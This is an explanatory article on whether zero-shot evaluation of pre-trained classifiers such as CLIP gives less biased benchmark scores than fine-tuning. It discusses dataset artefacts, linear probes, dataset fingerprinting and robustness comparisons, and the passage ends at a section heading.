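# Zero-shot evaluation of pre-trained classifiers, and whether it is less biased than fine-tuned evaluation

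## How a model is tested with and without task-specific training

Zero-shot evaluation tests a machine-learning model on a task for which it has had no specific training. In the classification tests discussed here, the model assigns an input, such as a photograph, a film review or a stretch of DNA, to one of several named classes. In the older and still common procedure, the model first trains on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test. In a zero-shot test, it gets only the names or short descriptions of the classes.

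A common argument is that zero-shot scores are less biased than fine-tuned scores, where "bias" means the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and its performance on the task in general. A model trained on a dataset may have learned patterns specific to it, such as its photographers' favourite angles or its annotators' rules of thumb, which raise its test score but don't help elsewhere. A model that never trained on the dataset had no chance to learn them. How far the argument holds depends a good deal on the details of the two procedures, which vary more than the labels "zero-shot" and "fine-tuned" suggest.

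### Pre-training, training splits and test splits

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Developers now usually begin with pre-training, a first round of general training on a large and varied dataset, before choosing a particular task. *Lecture 16* of Stanford's computer vision course (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) presents fine-tuning, few-shot use and zero-shot use as ways to apply the pre-trained network to separate tasks, which are called downstream tasks.

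Researchers measure performance on a downstream task with a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset with agreed labels and an agreed scoring method. The best known in image classification is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including dog breeds and kitchen utensils. Its two main parts are a training split of 1.28 million labelled images and a validation split of 50,000, which in practice serves as the test set. The score is usually top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's highest-ranked prediction matches the label.

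Dividing a dataset into splits stops a model from scoring well by memorising answers, but it protects less against peculiarities of the dataset as a whole. Dataset makers usually collect and label one pool of examples before dividing it, so both splits come from the same data-generating distribution, with the same sources, filters, annotators and labelling rules. The test split therefore shares the training split's peculiarities.

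### From zero-shot transfer to fine-tuning

Several procedures fall between giving a model only the class names and retraining all of its weights. They differ in how much of the labelled dataset they use and which weights they change.

| Procedure | What the dataset supplies before the test | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | Names or descriptions of the classes | None |
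| Few-shot evaluation | A few labelled examples per class, often between 1 and 16 | Those of a small added classifier, or none if the examples sit in a prompt |
| Nearest-neighbour test | The labelled training split, kept as a reference collection | None |
| Linear probe | The labelled training split | Only those of one added linear layer |
| Fine-tuning | The labelled training split | Those of the pre-trained model itself, usually along with a new output layer |

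The main part of an image model is an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, that summarises its content. For a linear probe, researchers freeze the encoder and train only a simple classifier on top. For each class, this classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. The largest image encoder in *Perception Encoder*, by Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), has 1.88 billion weights and works internally with vectors of 1,536 numbers. A linear probe on vectors of that length would adjust about 1.5 million weights for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while fine-tuning can adjust all 1.88 billion weights in the encoder.

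Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP models in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They preferred linear probes to fine-tuning, though they acknowledged that fine-tuning does better on most image datasets. One reason was the work involved, since testing 66 models on 27 datasets already meant tuning 1,782 evaluations. They also argued that fine-tuning adapts the encoder to each dataset and can therefore hide what pre-training failed to teach, whereas a linear probe is too inflexible to hide much.

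A test is zero-shot if it uses no labelled examples from the dataset; keeping the model's weights unchanged is not enough. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), for example, reports both a zero-shot test and a nearest-neighbour test on ImageNet. In the nearest-neighbour test, the evaluators run the training images through the encoder and store the resulting vectors. They then classify each test image using the labels of the training images with the closest vectors. This changes no weights, but it isn't zero-shot because it depends entirely on ImageNet's labelled images. Giving a language model five labelled examples in its prompt isn't zero-shot either, for the same reason.

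### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

The term "zero-shot" has an older sense that still causes confusion. Radford and colleagues explain that in computer vision, zero-shot learning usually meant recognising categories absent from training. For example, a model trained on labelled photographs of horses and tigers might have to identify a zebra from a description of its shape and stripes. The model has not seen the zebra class before, but it may have trained on photographs in the same style, labelled in the same way.

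Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" more broadly, to mean the transfer of a model to datasets absent from its training, and this is the sense relevant to the argument about bias. The classes need not be new. OpenAI gathered CLIP's 400 million pairs of images and texts by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, which included every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes. CLIP therefore had ample opportunity to learn what ImageNet's categories look like, although it did not train on ImageNet's labelled training split.

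Radford and colleagues used zero-shot tests to measure whether a model had learned a task, with an unseen dataset standing in for an unseen task. They conceded that the dataset is sometimes a poor substitute. One dataset they discussed, of house numbers from Google Street View, has a clear task, which is to transcribe street numbers. CIFAR-10, a popular collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, has no obvious task because researchers made it mainly to compare methods. On a dataset like CIFAR-10, they wrote, a zero-shot test measures how well a model copes with a change in the kind of image more than whether it can take on a new task. This also matters for defining bias, because "performance on the task in general" is clear only when someone can say what the task is.

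### How CLIP classifies without labelled examples

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length, called embeddings. During pre-training, CLIP takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and compares every image with every text. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs in each batch. This creates a shared space in which the embedding of a photograph of a boxer dog should lie near that of the words "a photo of a boxer dog".

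Nothing in this procedure mentions classification. Radford and colleagues obtained a classifier from it by treating the class names as candidate captions:

1. Put each class name into a template, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and run the resulting phrase through the text encoder. This gives one text embedding per class.
2. Run the test image through the image encoder to get its embedding.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.
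4. Multiply each similarity by a scale factor. CLIP learns the factor during pre-training, and OpenAI capped it at 100 to keep the training stable.
5. Turn the scaled similarities into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

The formula for the last three steps, which *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) sets out in nearly the same notation, is

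$$p_y = \frac{\exp(s\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_y)}{\sum_j \exp(s\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)}$$

where **v** is the image embedding and **w**<sub>y</sub> the text embedding of class *y*, both rescaled to length 1 so that their product equals the cosine, and *s* is the scale factor.

Suppose an image has cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20 with the names of three classes. Multiplying these by a scale factor of 100 gives 28, 24 and 20. A difference of 4 between two scaled values makes one class *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times as probable as the other, so the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. Without the scale factor, the probabilities would be nearly equal, at 0.347, 0.333 and 0.320. The order of the classes is the same in both cases, so the scale factor affects the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy.

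Evaluators rarely rely on a single template. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues wrote 80 templates and averaged the embeddings for each class, and evaluators still use the 80-template version. The wording of the templates can change the score by several points.

The formula describes a linear classifier. Each class has a fixed vector of weights, and an image's score for that class is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's embedding. A linear probe has the same form, apart from details such as an added constant for each class, but it learns its weights from labelled images, whereas CLIP's text encoder computes them from the class names. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another. An evaluator can compute the weights once and reuse them for every test image.

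A zero-shot score depends on both the image encoder and the text encoder, whereas a linear-probe score depends only on the image encoder. In *Xray-Visual Models*, a Meta report on encoders trained with posts from Facebook and Instagram, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) enlarged one model's text encoder in steps from 12 layers to 36. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.2% to 72.1%, while linear-probe accuracy stayed at 83.1%. The image embeddings had become no more useful to a probe, but the text encoder had become slightly better at producing classifier weights for them. A model with a good image encoder can therefore score poorly in zero-shot tests if its text encoder produces poor embeddings of the class names.

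### Classifying from a prompt

Language models need no special setup because they already take written questions as input. To test one on film reviews, an evaluator gives the model a review, asks whether the review is positive or negative, and either reads the generated answer or checks which of the two words the model assigns the higher probability.

Multimodal models, which accept images along with text, work in much the same way. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), the instruction begins "You are an ImageNet classifier", and the model must give exactly one label from a list of all 1,000 class names, guessing if it is uncertain. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, call this the closed-world task and compare it with two alternatives. In the multiple-choice task, the model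 picks from a few names, four in their experiments. In the open-world task, it names the object in its own words, and a text encoder then finds the class name closest in meaning to the answer.

Kisel and colleagues measured accuracy on the images of 625 ImageNet classes, using the original labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.4%; SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model from Google, scored 84.1%; and EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 90.1%. These scores can't be compared with scores on all 1,000 classes, because the 625 leave out many animal species that are hard to tell apart. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result doesn't show how well the multimodal models of late 2026 perform.

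### Zero-shot scores on ImageNet

*Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data* (Li, Jabri and colleagues, 2016; published at a conference in 2017) reported the first attempt at zero-shot transfer to standard image datasets, according to Radford and colleagues. Li, Jabri and colleagues trained a network on about 30 million Flickr photographs with English comments to predict which of 142,806 words and short phrases suited a picture. They then matched ImageNet's class names to those phrases. The model scored 11.5% on the full 1,000 classes, where always guessing the most common class would have scored 0.1%. It scored 35.2% on the 326 classes whose names were in its dictionary.

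Li and colleagues made an earlier version of the argument about bias when they suggested that models like theirs might fall short on established benchmarks because they "did not learn to exploit the biases of those ...". This is hard to accept as an explanation for an 11.5% score, since computer vision methods from before deep learning had reached about 50%. Their other explanation, that Flickr comments contain few examples of particular dog breeds, seems likelier. The test also broke the rule against using labelled examples from the test dataset, because the network started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

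CLIP, which was trained from random weights, scored 76.2% zero-shot on ImageNet in 2021. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard 2015 network trained on all 1.28 million of ImageNet's labelled images. Radford and colleagues then compared zero-shot CLIP on 27 datasets with a linear probe trained on ResNet-50 features using each dataset's labels. CLIP won on 16. It led by more than 20 points on datasets of cars and of food but trailed by more than 10 on flowers and aircraft, and it was weak at counting objects and detecting tumours in tissue. Because the ResNet-50 was an old and fairly small network by 2021, the 16 wins show only that zero-shot classification had become respectable.

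A comparison within CLIP is more informative because it holds the image encoder fixed. Averaged over 20 datasets, the zero-shot classifier did as well as a linear probe trained on four labelled images per class. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the class name, which specifies the concept directly, whereas a single photograph of a dog on a lawn leaves open whether the class is the dog, the breed or the lawn. The number of examples the probe needed varied widely between datasets. On two datasets, a probe trained on one example per class beat the zero-shot classifier, while on another it needed an estimated 184 per class to match it. On ImageNet it needed 16. When trained on the whole training split, the probe usually beat the zero-shot classifier by 10 to 25 points.

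Scores have since risen into the mid-80s. Bolya and colleagues, also at Meta, report 85.4% for their largest model. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, report 85.0% for theirs, compared with 82.5% for a classifier trained on ten labelled images per class. Mishra and colleagues (2026) report a best zero-shot result of 83.3%. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, scored higher than all of these at 86.3%, but it was trained on a private Google image collection that Bolya and colleagues consider "likely tuned for ImageNet". Tschannen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about DFN, a competing family of models, whose makers selected the training data with a filter they had fine-tuned on ImageNet. A model can meet the definition of zero-shot even if the benchmark's labels indirectly influenced its training.

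Several of these sources tested the same encoder with and without training on ImageNet's labelled images, so their scores show how much that training adds. The lowest scores here come from *CoRe* (2026), an experiment that trained one model to both recognise images and generate text from them, using only about 12 million image-caption pairs. The linear-probe figure for Perception Encoder comes from the comparison by Mishra and colleagues.

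| Image encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRe (2026) | 50.6% | 73.5% | 22.9 |
| Xray-Visual, base size (2026) | 72.2% | 83.1% | 10.9 |
| CLIP, best model (2021) | 76.2% | 85.4% | 9.2 |
| Xray-Visual, huge size (2026) | 80.0% | 87.4% | 7.4 |
| Perception Encoder, largest (2025) | 85.4% | 89.3% | 3.9 |

Labelled images improve accuracy less when the zero-shot classifier is stronger. In 2021, CLIP needed the full training split to reach the accuracy that the best encoder in the table had reached without it by 2025. The rows differ in image resolution and other settings, so the exact differences are not very informative, but the trend is too large for those settings to explain.

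It is harder to say what a model learns from the labelled images. Some of it must be knowledge that any user would want it to have, such as how to tell similar breeds of terrier apart. Some of it may apply only to ImageNet, such as how the annotators resolved doubtful cases or which object they tended to name in a crowded picture. Both kinds of knowledge raise accuracy on the 50,000 test images, but only the first would still help with other photographs of the same things.

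## The theoretical case that zero-shot scores are less biased

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook that students wrote in a seminar at LMU Munich, claims that a zero-shot test gives a "more unbiased" evaluation of a model because overfitting to the data-generating distribution cannot distort the result. Whether this is right depends on what overfitting means, and machine-learning researchers use the word for at least three different problems.

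### Three meanings of overfitting

The most familiar problem is overfitting to the training sample, where a model memorises individual examples and then does worse on new examples from the same source. A held-out split reveals this immediately. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) took three random sets of photographs from one large collection and trained a network to name the set to which each photograph belonged. The sets differed only by chance, so the network could only memorise the photographs. With 1,000 photographs per set, it reached 100% accuracy in training. On held-out photographs, such networks got about 33%, the same as guessing.

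Researchers overfit to a reused test set when they try many variants of a model on it and report the best score, which is partly due to luck. Scores on that test set can't reveal the problem, because they are what the researchers selected on, but scores on new examples from the same source would. The effect is usually small on a large test set. At 76% accuracy on 50,000 images, the standard error is about 0.19 points. The best score among 100 equally good variants would exceed their true accuracy by about half a point on average, and by less if the variants tend to make the same mistakes.

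The argument for zero-shot evaluation is that a fine-tuned model can overfit to the data-generating distribution, learning patterns that hold throughout the dataset but not in other datasets for the same task. Linzen (2020) points out in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that such a model still scores well on a held-out split, which shares the patterns. Testing on new examples from the same source would not reveal the problem either, since that requires a dataset from a different source.

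### Bias as a gap between datasets

Suppose that many datasets could represent a task, such as recognising animals in photographs. Write *A*(*f*, *D*) for the accuracy of model *f* on dataset *D*. The bias of the model's score on a benchmark *B* is then

$$\text{bias}(f,B) = A(f,B) - \mathbb{E}_D\,[A(f,D)]$$

where the last term is the model's expected accuracy over all the datasets that could represent the task. A positive bias means that the benchmark flatters the model.

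This gap is rarely zero for a single benchmark, because some datasets are easier than others for every model. The argument is about the average gap when someone picks the benchmark at random from the possible datasets. A zero-shot model stays the same whichever benchmark comes up, so its gaps average out to zero. A fine-tuned model depends on the pick. If *f*<sub>B</sub> is the model after training on *B*, its average gap is

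$$\mathbb{E}_B\,[A(f_B,B)] - \mathbb{E}_{B,D}\,[A(f_B,D)]$$

with *D* picked separately from *B*. This is normally positive, because training on a dataset helps more on that dataset than on others. Accuracy on training examples exceeds accuracy on new examples for the same reason, except that here whole datasets take the place of examples.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A benchmark contains equal numbers of cow and camel photographs. The background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand, in 90% of the benchmark's photographs but only 60% of those in other datasets for the task. The animal's shape, as far as the models can detect it, gives the right answer 80% of the time in every dataset.

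| Model | Benchmark | Other datasets | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, classifies by background | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Zero-shot, classifies by shape | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Zero-shot, learned the background cue in pre-training | 90% | 60% | 30 |

On the benchmark, the fine-tuned model beats the shape-based model by 10 points. Everywhere else it loses by 20.

Assuming that the fine-tuned model ignores shape is fair if errors in the two cues are independent, because ignoring shape then gives the highest accuracy on this benchmark. When shape and background disagree, the background is right more often, so the most accurate rule is to always follow the background. In data where the background matches only 60% of the time, the same reasoning favours shape.

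The table's last row follows from this too. The zero-shot model relies on shape only if shape predicted the animal better than the background did in its pre-training data. If the background matched the animal in more than 80% of the captioned photographs, following the background would be the best rule there too, and the zero-shot model would do no better than the fine-tuned one. Radford and colleagues warn in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations shared by its pre-training data and the test data. This is plausible here because most photographs of cows show them on grass.

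The error bounds in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) allow for the same problem. They include a separate term for distribution shift, though the paper's experiments do not measure it. A zero-shot model should therefore do best on datasets that resemble its pre-training data. If a benchmark resembles those data more closely than the task's other datasets do, the zero-shot score will overstate the model's performance on the task.

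### What an unbiased score requires

The averaging argument works only if the model does not depend on the benchmark. In practice, this means the pre-training data must not contain the benchmark's examples or near-copies of them, a problem known as contamination. Nobody may use benchmark results to choose the model or its prompts, and whoever selects the datasets must ignore how well they suit the model.

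Outsiders often can't check the first requirement. *Multimodal Deep Learning* points out that the makers of CLIP and two similar models, ALIGN and Florence, kept their training data private, so nobody else can confirm that the benchmarks were new to the models.

The rule against tuning is easy to break without noticing. *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers* (2021) used zero-shot tests so that side-effects of fine-tuning would not confound its findings. In its main test, models had to find the image that matches a sentence in Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. But the researchers had chosen among saved versions of each model by zero-shot performance on Flickr30k's validation split, so information from the dataset influenced which versions they tested. The harm was probably slight, since picking one of a few versions conveys far less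 about a dataset than training on thousands of its examples.

The choice of datasets can matter more. When Radford and colleagues compared linear probes, they began with 12 datasets chosen by other researchers, to avoid suspicion that they had picked favourable ones. CLIP led the best earlier model by an average of 2.6 points. On their own broader suite of 27 datasets, which added tasks such as reading text in images and recognising places, the lead was 5 points. SimCLRv2 trailed BiT-M on the 12 datasets but beat it on the 27. Radford and colleagues suggested that the older suite favoured tasks close to ImageNet. A sceptic could reply that the newer one favoured CLIP, and we can't tell from the scores which suite better represents vision in general.

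Dropping evaluation datasets after seeing the results raises a similar difficulty. In *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing sets of pre-training data, every model scored close to random guessing on five of the evaluation tasks. Leaving these tasks out of a comparison could be justified, since they barely help distinguish better models from worse ones. But an average without them would overstate how well the models do in general.

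### The price in variance

Even when a score meets all three requirements, it can be far from the truth, because being unbiased only means that the errors cancel out on average. The size of a typical error depends on how many datasets the evaluators use and how much accuracy varies between them. Assume that a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across datasets. The standard error of its average over 27 datasets, compared with that of a 76% score on 50,000 images, is then

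$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{27}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points} \qquad\text{against}\qquad 100\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times 0.24}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.19 \text{ points}$$

The average over datasets is about 20 times less precise. A 95% confidence interval extends about 7.5 points on either side of it, and reducing the standard error to one point would take 400 datasets.

The assumed spread is realistic. *Multimodal Deep Learning* lists CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on 12 datasets, from 37.2% on types of aircraft to 95.7% on CIFAR-10, and the standard deviation of those scores is about 17 points. The datasets cover several tasks, so the spread for a single well-defined task could be smaller, but there would also be fewer datasets to average.

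The two standard errors measure uncertainty about different quantities. The 0.19-point error applies to accuracy on more images from ImageNet's own source. When a single ImageNet score is used to estimate accuracy on image classification in general, its uncertainty includes the full 20-point spread, however many images it uses and whether or not the model was fine-tuned. The extra variance therefore comes from estimating accuracy on a broader range of data, and it would also be present for a fine-tuned model tested on many datasets.

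Comparisons between models are less uncertain than estimates of a single model's accuracy, because a hard dataset is usually hard for all models. On the same 12 datasets, Florence beat CLIP by an average of 6.1 points in zero-shot tests. The standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, compared with about 5 for CLIP's own average. We can therefore rank two models fairly well with a modest number of datasets, even when their general accuracy remains quite uncertain.

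### Cues in language datasets

This matters because datasets have quirks that a model can benefit from learning. The clearest evidence comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task from 2015, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each label.

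The workers took shortcuts. In one premise, a woman sells bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. To write a contradiction, a worker said that she is *not* taking money for any of her sticks. For the neutral hypothesis, a worker added that she is selling them to help provide for her family. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, named such patterns annotation artefacts. They trained a simple classifier on single words and word pairs to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It did well, even though inference requires the premise.

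In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that received only the hypothesis scored 64% and 72% on SNLI's evaluation set, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. Hypotheses written by language models instead of paid workers also contained cues to their labels. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns. Averaging over several machine-written datasets would not cancel a shared pattern. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists the original cues, "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", as the main signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model.

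A cue like this helps on SNLI but does not hold in general. Linzen points out, for example, that "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping", despite the "not".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether fine-tuned models rely on three faulty rules about sentence structure. One is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, and the other two are that it entails any unbroken stretch of itself and any of its grammatical parts. These rules often give the right answer in ordinary datasets, so McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, with many examples where the rules fail. Models trained on MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but with sentences from several genres, did very poorly on HANS. They included BERT, Google's 2018 language model and one of the best at the time. According to Linzen, BERT is likely to conclude from "the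 detective followed the suspect" that the suspect followed the detective, even though it does well on MNLI's test set.

Linzen also reports that BERT's sensitivity to word order varied widely with the starting weights of the added classifier and the order of the fine-tuning examples. Its sensitivity improved when researchers added training examples in which word order mattered. Pre-training had evidently left BERT able to learn the right rule, but the original fine-tuning data did little to teach that rule.

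BERT is out of date, but these experiments are about how datasets reward shortcuts, and the 2024 and 2026 results suggest that the shortcuts are still there. The experiments support half of the argument, that training on a dataset can inflate the score on it. They don't show that a zero-shot model would avoid such shortcuts, since it could, for instance, have learned to associate "not" with contradiction during pre-training.

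### Networks that recognise a dataset

Image datasets also have recognisable patterns. In 2011, computer vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". It did much better than chance. Liu and He repeated the game with three far larger collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, from the wider internet; and DataComp, from a general crawl of the web. Their network identified the right source for 84.7% of held-out images, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. When ImageNet replaced DataComp, the larger network's accuracy rose to 92.7%.

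These scores are on held-out images, so they show that characteristics shared across a whole collection carried over from the training images, as the argument about data-generating distributions predicts. In Liu and He's random sets, by contrast, memorised details of individual images did not help with new images.

What the networks had learned is less clear. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy mostly stayed between 75% and 81%. They took this as a sign that the networks relied on more than technical traces. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree. The collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint marks. Saleknia and Sabokrou fed trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the networks assigned between 746 and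 831 of them to DataComp. When the researchers disturbed the marks by resizing every image twice, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped images by content, using a general-purpose image encoder and no dataset labels. The groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time, so they concluded that the collections differ in content much less than the earlier scores imply.

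The collections do still differ in content. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had a model describe each image in one sentence and then trained a classifier on the sentences alone. It named the right collection 63.8% of the time, even though sentences carry no resizing marks. A classifier given only outlines of the image regions, coloured by type of object, was right 69.8% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves found that YFCC leans towards outdoor scenes, CC towards people and clothing, and DataComp towards product pictures. The 84.7% figure exaggerates the role of content, but 47% probably underestimates it, because their grouping method would miss differences that are consistent but too slight to dominate the groups.

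Whether a cue correlates with the class labels matters more for benchmark scores than whether it is technical or meaningful. If every photograph in a dataset has the same resizing marks, a network can use them to recognise the dataset but not to tell a cat from a dog. The marks would help with that only if they differed between the classes, for example because the cat photographs came from one website and the dog photographs from another. "Name That Dataset" therefore shows that datasets have distinctive features which networks can easily learn, but not how much those features raise classification scores. The hypothesis-only tests are stronger evidence of the effect on scores, because the models in those tests predict the class labels themselves.

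Pre-training data have the same kind of fingerprint, which weakens the case for zero-shot evaluation. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) found that a classifier could identify which of three language-model pre-training datasets a passage came from 74.8% of the time, even though all three (C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb) come from the same web archive and were filtered in similar ways. The researchers then trained language models on such datasets and had them generate text. From that text, a classifier trained on the original datasets could identify which one each model had been trained on. A zero-shot model has not learned the benchmark's patterns from the benchmark itself, but it does learn those of its pre-training data, and the two may overlap.

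### Who makes the argument, and for what

Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, distinguished between solving a dataset and solving a task. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it without further training on four other question-answering datasets. The tests are question answering rather than classification, and they are scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. In a separate experiment, they trained BERT on all five datasets and two inference datasets at once.

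| Test dataset | F1 after training on SQuAD only | F1 after training on all the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QuAC | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 88.2 |

After training on SQuAD alone, BERT scored 30 points higher on SQuAD than its average on the other four datasets. By the definition above, that is a rough estimate of the bias in its SQuAD score as a measure of question answering. Not all of this gap comes from overfitting. When BERT was trained on every dataset, it still scored 9 points higher on SQuAD than on the others, so SQuAD seems to be an easier test. QuAC, in particular, stayed hard after training. Perhaps 20 of the 30 points reflect what BERT had learned specifically about SQuAD.

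Yogatama and colleagues proposed rewarding models that learn a new task from few examples, rather than evaluating them zero-shot. They measured this with a "codelength". The model predicts each batch of labels after training on the earlier batches, and the codelength is the total number of bits needed to correct its predictions, so a model that learns quickly has a shorter one. Training BERT on related tasks before SQuAD cut the codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits but raised the final F1 only from 86.5 to 87.1. Almost all of that improvement would not have shown up in an ordinary fine-tuned score.

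Linzen criticized the standard procedure of the time, which was to pre-train a model on any amount of text, fine-tune it on a benchmark's training split, and test it on examples from the same source. Linzen argued that this procedure rewards models for learning the statistical patterns of a particular dataset, which arguably makes comparisons with people unfair. The models are trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of the dataset's quirks, while the human annotators have to rely on their general understanding of language.

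Linzen recommended benchmarks with no training split, because nobody may ever manage to build a dataset without unintended regularities. Models would still need to learn what the task is, but from a separate dataset. This removes the bias without requiring zero-shot evaluation. In the invented example, a model fine-tuned on one of the other collections of cows and camels, where the background is a poor guide, would learn to rely on shape and score 80% on every collection. Fine-tuning causes the bias only when the training and test data come from the same source.

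CLIP's success would also have addressed only part of Linzen's complaint. Linzen objected to benchmarks that ignore the amount of pre-training, noting that T5, a leading language model at the time, had trained on about 130 billion words, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. Zero-shot evaluation doesn't discourage large-scale pre-training and, if anything, gives developers a reason to pre-train on even more data.

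Radford and colleagues cite both papers in support of zero-shot and few-shot testing on broad sets of tasks. They reasoned that a zero-shot model can't exploit patterns found only in a distribution it never trained on. They expected such models to have higher effective robustness, meaning better accuracy on shifted test sets than their scores on the original test sets would predict. They also raised a separate objection, that fine-tuning can mask weak pre-training. Suppose two encoders reach 90% after fine-tuning, but only one had learned anything useful about animals during pre-training. Both scores could be accurate for the fine-tuned models, on any dataset, and still be a poor guide to what pre-training had achieved.

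Some researchers choose zero-shot tests for more practical reasons. *DataComp* uses them so that participants don't have to fine-tune their models, and to measure how well models generalise without further training. It also reports that zero-shot and linear-probe results on ImageNet followed similar trends. This is a useful check on the argument that zero-shot scores are less biased, because a bias changes the ranking of models only when it raises some scores more than others, as in a comparison between a fine-tuned model and a zero-shot one.

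### When the benchmark matches the intended use

The definition of bias assumes that people care about accuracy across many datasets, and often they don't. A factory that sorts parts under one fixed camera needs a model that works with that camera, lighting and conveyor belt. If the background there reliably indicates the right answer, the model should use it. The factory cares about accuracy on new examples from the same source, which an ordinary held-out split estimates without bias and with little variance. A zero-shot model that ignores the local patterns would be less accurate. Linzen grants that models which excel at the standard recipe "have considerable value in applications".

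Many cases lie in between. In the example of cows and camels, let *q* be the share of photographs in actual use that come from the benchmark's source. The fine-tuned model's accuracy in use is then (60 + 30*q*)%, while the shape-based model's is 80%. The fine-tuned model is better when *q* is more than two-thirds, but its benchmark score of 90% is still higher than its accuracy in use unless *q* is 1.

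This reply is convincing when the benchmark is the user's own data, but weaker for public benchmarks, since hardly anyone needs to classify more photographs collected the way ImageNet's were. Even a user's own data may soon change. Saleknia and Sabokrou note that medical models trained on scans from one hospital or one manufacturer's scanner often fail at another institution, where the equipment, procedures and patients differ. A held-out score from the first hospital is a fair guide to the model's accuracy there only until the hospital replaces its scanner.

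## Comparisons of existing models across different test sets

If training on a dataset inflates a model's score on it, classifiers trained on ImageNet should be less accurate on other pictures of the same classes, and zero-shot models should lose less accuracy. Researchers can look for this pattern without training any models. They test many existing models on both the original test set and a second set from a different source, then plot the two accuracies against each other.

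*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models across different test sets. The models differed very little in their robustness to new test sets. Among the 78 with standard training, accuracy on ImageNet explained between 83% and 100% of the variance in accuracy on each of four new sets. A better architecture raised accuracy on both ImageNet and the new sets, along the same line.

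They fitted the line to logits instead of raw accuracies. The logit of an accuracy *x* is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A straight line through raw accuracies eventually predicts accuracies above 100%, whereas logits have no upper limit. Logits also give more weight to gains near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 to the logit, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41.

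### A second test set for ImageNet

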